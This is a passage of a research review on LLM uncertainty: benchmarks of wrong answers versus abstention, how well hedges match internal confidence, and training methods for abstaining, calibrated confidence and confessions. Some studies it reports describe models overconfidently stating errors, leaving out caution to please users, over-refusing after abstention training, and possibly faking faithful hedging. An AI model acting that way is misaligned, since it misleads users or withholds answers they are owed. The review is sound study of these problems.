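Newer models can also drop their caution when a user asks for something practical. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 six business findings that didn't establish cause and effect. In one, staff wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time. Half the prompts asked for an academic examination of the finding and half for management advice. Each model answered each prompt ten times, for a total of 480 replies.

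A reply counted as cautious only if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause. A general remark like "please consider carefully" wasn't enough. By this standard, 92% to 100% of each model's academic replies were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of its advice.

Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the finding. In the other five, the user wanted a proposal or a way to explain one, and only 1 of 200 replies was cautious. Okumura noticed this difference after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. But it suggests that a request to justify a decision affects caution more than a business setting does.

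When Okumura replied to the models' advice with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships", the models showed caution in 71% to 100% of the cases where they hadn't before. They could therefore identify the problems, but mostly didn't mention them when asked for advice.

However, the academic prompt also told the models to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the advice prompt didn't. Much of the difference in results may therefore come from that instruction rather than the setting, which would be another case of models using what they know only when the prompt points to it. Okumura suspects that training for helpfulness is responsible, but the study compared prompts, not stages of training. Claude Opus 4.7 also did the grading. Okumura checked 50 of the grades it gave its own advice and agreed with 90% of them.

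### Are the best models learning more or declining more?

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declines every question scores 0. When the testing company Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to fewer hallucinations, but the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to more right answers.

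Of Google's next two models, the newer one scored higher because it made fewer errors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 33, although Artificial Analysis found that it got 55% of the questions right, slightly fewer than Gemini 3 Pro's 56%. Wrong answers fell from roughly 40 per 100 questions to about 22.

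Anthropic's gains came mostly from knowledge. When Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the record to accuracy, not a low hallucination rate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but also more incorrectly, and the two changes cancelled out.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads this version with a score of 67. The table breaks down the scores of the three models, with the wrong answers calculated from the published figures.

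| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Fable 5.2 left about as many questions unanswered as Fable 5.1, so its higher score comes from more right answers and fewer wrong ones. It also seems to guess less often when it doesn't know. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to about 57%, compared with 73% for Fable 5.1. This comparison is rough because the test versions differ. The scores also don't measure Fable alone, because it passes some questions to another Claude model. Fable 5 did this with 9% of questions.

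By contrast, two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they didn't get right. Their scores can't be above 64, the third-highest score on the list, so they got at most about 65% of the questions right and left at least a third unanswered or partly answered.

A low rate of wrong answers isn't impressive by itself, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know, along with much that it does. On the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest listed rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

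The penalty for wrong answers determines which approach scores better. AA-Omniscience takes off one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of nine points, Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while declining every question would score zero. The two Gemini models would stay above zero as long as they got more than about 27% right. Fable might decline more often if the questions stated the higher penalty, but the published scores don't show whether it would.

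## Do a model's words of confidence match its internal state?

Scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined leaves out how the model words them. A model can add "probably" to a guess, which helps the reader if the word appears more often on wrong answers than on correct ones. Researchers have compared such wording both with whether the answers are correct and with the model's intrinsic confidence, and the two comparisons can give different results.

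### Scoring the match

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, divide a reply into separate claims and give each claim two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that someone would give the claim judging only by the wording of the reply. Intrinsic confidence is 1 minus the share of further sampled answers that contradict the claim. Then

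faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence| over all the claims

Suppose a model writes that a bridge crosses the Severn and opened in 1931. None of its other answers contradict the river, so its confidence there is 1.0. Four in ten give a different year, so its confidence in the date is 0.6. If readers take a plain statement as certain and "probably" as 60%, the possible wordings score as follows:

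| Wording | Gap for the river | Gap for the date | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims stated plainly | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "Probably" on the date only | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "Probably" on both claims | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

A model that hedges every claim scores no better here than one that hedges none. The reader also learns nothing from its hedges, because if every claim is marked "probably", the marked claims are right exactly as often as the model is overall.

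Averaging these scores over many questions can mislead. A model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average confidence, so if that average is 0.9, it scores 0.9 without ever expressing uncertainty. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bands by confidence and weight the bands equally. On this adjusted score, called cMFG, a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5.

A score above 0.5 is not enough to show that a model's hedges follow its confidence, although Yona and colleagues and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) both treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence. A model that worded every claim to sound 50% likely would score 0.75 even though its wording never varied, because the gaps between its wording and its confidence would range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25.

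Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, and they scored 0.52 to 0.57. When the prompt told them to hedge uncertain answers, the best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra. The models hedged more with this prompt, but they often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones firmly. Those models are old, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* still puts typical scores for leading models in 2026 at 0.5 to 0.7, lower than a model would score by always expressing moderate confidence.

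### How often do models hedge unprompted?

*Wrong with Confidence* measured the hedges that models use without being asked. The study gave five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without its main subject. For example, "Of which tribe was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, compared with 88.9% of their right ones. For wrong answers, the rate ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedges were too rare to separate wrong answers from right ones well, with an AUROC of only 0.56.

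Leaving the subject out of a question hardly changed how often the models hedged. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A model has an obvious reason to hedge when it has to guess which chief the user means, but the models usually sounded the same as when the question specified the chief.

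The 75.3% is probably too high, because the scoring rules counted answers containing "likely" or "generally" as plain statements. The system prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The service that ran the models returned no output probabilities, and the researchers dropped a planned test of whether the models gave the same answers when asked again. The study can therefore show that the wording was a poor guide to the truth, but not whether the models' confidence was low when they wrote the unhedged errors.

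Everyday chatbots also leave out qualifications. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, but several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated facts as current.

### Does "likely" mean the same thing each time?

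A model might use hedges consistently but in its own way. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was quite confident, readers who knew this habit could still interpret the word, but others would be misled. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedges consistently in this way, using 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

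The researchers told the models to hedge when uncertain, using at most one hedging expression per sentence. For each expression, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences that contained it. They used that average to predict the model's intrinsic confidence in new sentences with the same expression. If "likely" averaged 0.8 and a new sentence with "likely" had a confidence of 0.6, the error was 0.2.

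The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so knowing what its hedges meant on one kind of question didn't help much in interpreting them on another. In several models, the confidence behind an expression was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "likely" went with higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones.

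Gemini 3.1 Pro had some of the smallest errors, but this seems to be mainly because its expressions all went with nearly the same confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the expressions' average confidences was only 8% of the mean. This makes the confidence behind each expression easy to predict, but the reader learns little from the model's choice of "possibly" over "likely". Larger models generally used each expression more consistently but distinguished less between expressions.

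The order of the expressions looked more consistent, but for many of these models, whether there is a hedge matters more than which hedge it is. Liu and Cohan ranked the expressions by confidence and compared the rankings between datasets. Most models had correlations of about 0.7 or more, but the rankings included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it stayed at about 0.78 for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

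### Do numbers work better than words?

Numerical ratings avoid the vagueness of words like "likely". In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, the researchers compared each rating with the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

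Settings with higher average probabilities also tended to have higher average ratings, with a correlation of 0.48. But across individual questions within a setting, the correlation averaged only 0.135. Many models rated nearly every answer close to the top of the scale, so their ratings did little to distinguish between answers. The output probabilities of instruction-tuned models were also bunched near 1. This lack of variation in both measures explains some of the weak correlation. The probabilities are also an imperfect measure of uncertainty.

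Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the ratings and weakened their link to the output probabilities. An instruction to report the probabilities in the final layer brought no significant improvement.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared stated percentages with hedges in 23 models and seven languages. They converted each hedge to a number using native speakers' estimates of how confident the model sounded. On multiple-choice questions, output probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges and, last, stated percentages. The stated percentages tended to be multiples of 5. With four options, models sometimes gave their preferred answer a confidence below 25%, which is lower than the chance of being right by picking at random.

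The ranking changed when the researchers removed the answer options and tested a smaller group of models. Hedges then had a calibration error of 0.49, while the average token probability, which partly reflects how fluent the sentence is, had an error of 0.54. Both errors are too large for either measure to be used as a probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) similarly found that whether stated confidence or token probability looks better can depend on the choice of comparison, even for identical answers.

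*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was least reliable on questions that were hard for them, where it exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points and their token probabilities by 25 to 60 points. On easier benchmarks, stated confidence and token probabilities differed much less in calibration, and neither was consistently better calibrated.

The language of the question also matters. Terranova and colleagues tested seven languages and found the best calibration in English, though its lead over French was not significant. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence was worse calibrated in African languages, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.43 for token probability.

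### What does stated confidence measure?

If stated confidence is a poor match for both accuracy and output probability, it may instead reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer, as Kumaran (2026) proposes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

The experiment had two stages. First, a model answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence in that answer. The prompts made no mention of abstaining. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to commit, in which case a fictitious user would see the answer, or to abstain, in which case the user would see "I don't know". Kumaran then calculated

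decision–truth gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness

A positive gap means the rating predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. Across eight models, four of which reasoned before answering, the gap averaged +0.16. The gap for output probabilities was close to zero. The result held when Kumaran removed a line encouraging caution from the prompt.

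The gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right, states that estimate, and abstains whenever the estimate is below 70%. The estimate then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, even if it is a poor predictor of whether the model's answers are right.

To test whether the models' confidence ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, Kumaran took the four models that didn't reason first and removed from their ratings whatever could be predicted from their corrected output probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Kumaran argues that if the ratings were only noisy estimates, the remainder should predict neither.

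That doesn't follow if the model abstains by comparing the rating, including its noise, with a threshold. Anything that lowers the rating, even at random, then makes abstention more likely, so the remainder would predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found. A consistent misjudgement, such as overconfidence about familiar subjects, would have the same effect. The experiment therefore shows that a substantial part of stated confidence affects the decision to abstain but is unrelated to correctness. It doesn't show whether that part is a readiness to commit to an answer or a mistaken estimate of being right.

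The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B don't settle the same question either. Just after the model's answer, and before any mention of abstention, one probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, the abstention probe reached only 0.68, so most of the information about the decision appears once the model has an answer to assess. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that didn't overlap with output probability also changed how often the model abstained.

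The link between confidence and behaviour may not hold for all behaviour. Pal and colleagues tested models with bets, searches and challenges from users, and found that stated confidence matched the models' choices less closely than output probabilities did. In Kumaran's second stage, the model judged an answer it had already rated, so the two tasks were unusually similar.

A model's stated confidence is therefore better evidence of whether it would stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right. Whatever led the model to choose a wrong answer may also lead it to rate that answer highly.

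Stated confidence can still help to rank answers. In a small test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times. Choosing the most common answer gave the right one 73.1% of the time, and weighting each answer by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%. Stated confidence may also be relatively more useful in reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text rather than concentrated in the final answer. In Kumaran's tests of such models, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than output probability did in four of seven comparisons. The numbers should be checked against known answers to questions of the same kind before anyone relies on them.

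### How readers judge an answer

Most users never see a probability and have to judge from the text whether an answer is correct. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each was to be correct. The questions were hard enough that most participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge.

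When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence on the same questions. Much of the information that the internal confidence carried about errors therefore did not reach the participants. They also greatly overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

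The researchers then varied the tone and length of the explanations. Participants trusted answers that began with "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and its certainty. The extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. A long explanation can therefore make people trust a wrong answer more, even without confident wording.

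To simulate faithful wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the existing ratings in which the tone happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The study did not test a model that adjusts its own tone. Although participants could better tell which answers to doubt, they didn't know the right ones, so matching the tone didn't make them more accurate when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves.

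Even a well-chosen hedge has no exact meaning. In the study by Terranova and colleagues, English speakers gave each expression a range of probabilities, on average from 39% to 61%. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest expressions as more confident than English speakers did, while Japanese speakers read the strongest ones as less confident. The study had only seven to ten people per language, so these differences are rough, but they suggest that a model can't simply translate its English hedges into other languages.

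### Hedging as a third choice

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias argue that a model should be able to hedge instead of having to choose between answering firmly and abstaining. Suppose a model has well-calibrated confidence of 60% in each of 100 answers. Abstaining on all of them avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. Stating them all firmly keeps the right answers but misleads the reader 40 times. Hedging keeps the right answers and warns the reader that any of the 100 could be wrong.

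Yona, Geva and Matias define a hallucination as an error stated with confidence, so by that definition the 40 hedged errors aren't hallucinations. But they are still false, and how much harm they do depends on whether the reader can check them.

The proposal's main attraction is that it seems achievable. To be faithful, a model only needs wording that matches how consistently it would give the same answer. Developers can measure that consistency by sampling, without an answer key. Abstaining only when wrong would require information about which answers are false, and the model may lack it.

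Yona, Geva and Matias answer the objection that users prefer decisive answers by saying that a model can mark a single date or line of code as doubtful without hedging the whole reply, and that their proposal doesn't cover creative writing. They also acknowledge that a model could learn to imitate faithfulness, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. A good faithfulness score can't rule this out, so researchers would need the same kind of intervention they use to test abstention.

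A more basic limit is that a faithful model can still be confidently wrong. A faithful model would have hedged where DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. But a model that gives the same wrong date every time has an intrinsic confidence of 1.0, so it gets a perfect faithfulness score for stating that date firmly. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes" and leave them to work on teaching models more facts.

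Simhi and colleagues found that models counted as certain in 10% to 40% of the errors they provoked. If the same were true of a model that gets 25 of 100 questions wrong, it would state roughly 3 to 10 errors with confidence even with wording that matched its internal certainty. Such wording would also often fail to flag errors that draw on real associations with a person, since agreement among samples barely distinguished them from right answers.

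Post-training could make the problem worse. The calculation with 100 answers assumed that 60% confidence means 60% accuracy, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models weren't reliably calibrated. Training that makes a model repeat its most common answer more often also raises its intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is right, so a firm tone becomes faithful even if the model has learned nothing. Yona, Geva and Matias list preserving the uncertainty signal through post-training as an open problem.

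A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would need some signal other than its own consistency to hedge that answer. The probe in *HACK* did almost as well on high-certainty errors as on others, which suggests that hidden states sometimes contain such a signal. But a hedge based on that probe would lower the faithfulness score, because the score would still count the model as certain.

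## Can training teach a model to admit ignorance?

Developers could train a model to decline or hedge when its internal signals point to an error. But if the training examples include many birthdays of minor footballers that the model gets wrong, it may learn only to answer "I don't know" whenever someone asks for one. The model would then do well on a test of similar questions, but it would fail on a footballer whose birthday it could give correctly, and on kinds of questions that the training left out.

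### Learning from labels

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method in *R-Tuning*. They asked a model each training question once and checked its reply. They then wrote out the correct answer, added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, and fine-tuned the model on these texts.

Models trained this way ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than models given ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons on subjects the training had covered, but in only four of six on new subjects. A variant identified uncertain questions without an answer key, by asking the model each question ten times and marking the half with the most varied answers as unsure. This variant generally worked even better.

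The labels describe what the model knew before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it knows. R-Tuning even trains the model on the correct answers to questions marked "unsure", so a label can become wrong during the training that uses it. The labels also don't include the reason for being unsure, so the model can match them by learning to doubt certain kinds of question.

This kind of training can make a model decline questions it used to answer correctly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of R-Tuning that replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the model had failed a question in all 256 attempts. Across four sets of factual questions, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61% to 11%, but also its right answers from 23% to 10%. On school maths problems, which the training did not include, a model trained this way declined 91% of the questions and got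 2% right, compared with 83% before training. Some of that loss came from fine-tuning in general, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left only 16% right. But the ordinary version never declined, so the abstentions came from the "I don't know" labels.

### Rewarding abstention

Wei and colleagues' own method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed labels. The model answers each question several times. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Training then compares each reply with the others in its group:

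advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that two of eight replies are right, two are abstentions and four are wrong. The average reward is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25, so the abstentions, which score 0, are above average and training encourages them, though less than the right answers. With four right and two wrong, the average is +0.25 and training discourages abstention. Training therefore encourages abstention only when wrong answers outnumber right ones. If the model learns a fact during training, right answers to that question come to outnumber wrong ones and the pressure to abstain on it disappears.

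Under a right-or-wrong reward, a group that contains only abstentions and errors teaches the model nothing, because every reply has the same reward.

The table compares the two rewards, averaged over the same four question sets. The models had no documents to consult.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
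| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The training questions came from only one of the four sets, so most of these results show transfer to sets the model wasn't trained on. On Natural Questions, one of the new sets, Llama's wrong answers fell from 49% to 31% while its right answers stayed at 44%. On the school maths problems, where R-Tuning had done very badly, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

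These averages don't show how the model chooses what to decline. One of the new sets, MuSiQue, has multi-step questions, and untrained Llama got only about 10% of them right. A model that had learned to decline every question that looked multi-step would therefore have lost few right answers there. The maths result is harder to explain this way, because a model that simply doubted hard-looking questions would probably have lost some right answers.

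Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 points, Llama declined to answer 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions in a test where it could consult documents. Training can therefore move a model's threshold for abstaining, which the prompts in Moon's experiments mostly failed to do. The researchers conclude that 0 is the best reward, but their main score, right answers minus wrong ones, also gives no points for abstaining. If an abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with the half-point reward would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. The best reward depends on how harmful errors are, and this training doesn't teach the model to adjust when a user says that errors are more or less harmful.

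### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could instead answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the reward

reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts.

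Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 1 − 0.0025 ≈ 1.00 | −0.9025 | 0.3 × 0.9975 − 0.7 × 0.9025 ≈ −0.33 |

If p is the chance that an answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence in it, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p. The average reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

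The first term of the reward is essential. With the squared penalty alone, a model that honestly reports 30% confidence in its answer would average −0.21, while one that deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence would score a perfect 0. With the full reward, the deliberate error still scores 0, but the honest answer averages 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove that the squared penalty can be replaced only by certain bounded scoring rules. The logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, has no lower limit. If it replaced the squared penalty in this example, the honest answer would average about −0.31, again less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

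Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text, then tested it on six other sets of questions, including trivia, maths and science.

| | Training task: right | AUROC | Calibration error | New tasks: right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
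| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and it made the model's previously useless confidence moderately informative. Calibration was nearly perfect on the training task, but on new tasks the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. After training on maths instead, the error was 10 percentage points on maths and 25 on other tasks. On unfamiliar questions, the model could still give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

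The calibration-trained model normally writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, but most of its improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error on the training task rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write the same kind of analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

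On the training task, good calibration didn't require access to the model's internal state. Damani and colleagues had removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model could do well by checking whether the evidence was there. They also trained a separate classifier that saw only the text of the question and the reply. It reached an AUROC of 0.66 when judging the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, close to the 0.69 of the calibration-trained model judging itself. On new tasks, the classifier fell to 0.58, while the calibration-trained model stayed at 0.68. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own answers can draw on the hidden states that produced them, that reasoning about uncertainty helps, and that the model may learn more robustly because its accuracy keeps changing during training. The experiment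 doesn't separate these explanations.

### Matching wording and detail to confidence

The calibration reward compares the model's stated confidence with the truth, so it needs known correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) mainly rewards stated confidence that matches the model's intrinsic confidence, with smaller rewards for correctness and factual calibration. The model writes a confidence figure after each sentence, and the training compares that figure with how consistently the model's other sampled replies support the sentence.

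Their method, RLMF, also asks the model to predict what share of its confidence figures will match. From the predicted and actual shares, they compute

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a reply is more faithful than the average in its group, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the model predicted the reply's faithfulness more accurately. If 80% of the figures match, for example, a model that predicted 90% gets a multiplier of 1.99, and one that predicted 20% gets 1.64. Among these replies, training therefore favours those whose faithfulness the model judged well.

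After training on 2,000 questions from PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B's average faithfulness on ten datasets rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.54 to 0.83. With the same training but no multiplier, Llama scored 0.77 and Qwen only 0.51. Neither model became less accurate. Faithfulness was measured with a revised version of cMFG, on which a model that always expressed moderate confidence would score 0.75. But Liu and colleagues found that expressed confidence matched intrinsic confidence about equally well at every level of intrinsic confidence, which would not happen if a model always expressed the same confidence.

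The trained model expresses its uncertainty as numbers. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, receives the reply with suitable expressions for each number and rewrites it to include hedges. Developers can therefore change the style of hedging without retraining, but the wording depends on a separate system. The training target is the right one, because faithfulness is judged only against the model's own samples. The model might still estimate its consistency from how hard a question looks. Because the training transfers from PopQA to maths and other tasks, the model probably isn't relying on a habit tied to particular topics, but it could be relying on a general sense of difficulty.

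A model can also leave out the details it is unsure of. Srinivas and colleagues found that larger base models preferred wrong specific completions to true general ones. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) try to train models to do the opposite. They ask a model for a fact, such as Albert Einstein's date of birth, 20 times. If at least 16 replies agree on the year 1879 but not on the day, they train the model to reply with the year. If the replies don't agree at any level, they train it to say "I don't know". A second set of training examples uses the most specific correct answer that the model can pick out from 20 wrong ones.

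To compare precise answers with vague ones, they score a correct date by how far it narrows down a period of 1,000 years:

score = ln(1,000 / length of the stated period in years) / ln(1,000 × 365)

A full date scores 1, a year 0.54 and a century 0.18, while any wrong answer scores −1. A model that is certain to get the year right should therefore give the full date only if that date has more than a 77% chance of being correct.

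On dates, training raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score from 0.20 to 0.38. A fixed rule that cut its original answers down to the year would have scored 0.29, so some of the gain came from adapting to the question. The largest model, Gemma 4 31B, improved from −0.03 to 0.16, less than the 0.30 it would have scored with the fixed rule. On new kinds of fact, Gemma's accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but it also gave wrong answers in 916 cases where the original model had abstained. Ellinger and Groh suspect that requiring only 16 of 20 replies to agree may have made it more likely to answer.

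Their follow-up test addresses the footballer problem more directly. They compared only questions about the same kind of fact, and checked whether the trained models became vaguer where the original model's token probabilities had been low. All four models did so on all three new datasets, with the odds of becoming vaguer between 1.3 and 11.3 times as high. A rule such as "be vague about authors" can't explain a difference among questions about authors, but "be vague about obscure authors" still could.

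### A failed attempt to teach verbal confidence

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply the confidence that the consistency of ten sampled answers would indicate. Before training, the model gave nearly every answer the highest confidence, and these ratings had an AUROC of 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A probe on its hidden states reached up to 0.84, so the hidden states contained information that was missing from the model's stated confidence.

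Before collecting any evaluation data, Cacioli registered the method, the predictions and a stopping rule. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli then fine-tuned it to give its most common answer with a confidence based on how many of the ten replies were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all. As planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it false answers.

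The model's AUROC fell to 0.51 and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, which met the rule for stopping. The filter had removed almost every example of low confidence, so the model could fit the training data by always outputting 95% confidence.

Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, which was not in the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.77, above the 0.70 for the entropy of the model's first token. But the model almost always gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it marked 5% and 77% of those it marked 95%, so it had learned to sort answers into two groups but not to give calibrated probabilities. Accuracy again fell to 50%. Training the model on its own wrong answers is unlikely to have caused the drop, because accuracy had fallen just as much with the filter in place.

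The paper describes the training as compressing the model's self-consistency, but the targets are based on how many replies are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, yet its target is 5%. This may be an advantage, because it could teach the model to doubt errors that sampling misses. It also means that Cacioli's reported AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples is not a fair benchmark, because calculating it requires the answer key.

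As a control, Cacioli trained another copy with the confidence targets shuffled between questions, and its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level. The improvement therefore didn't come merely from practice with the format. But shuffling breaks the targets' link to the kind of question as well as their link to the model's internal state, so this control can't show which of the two the model learned.

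### Confessing to a mistake

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession" when asked. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the answer.

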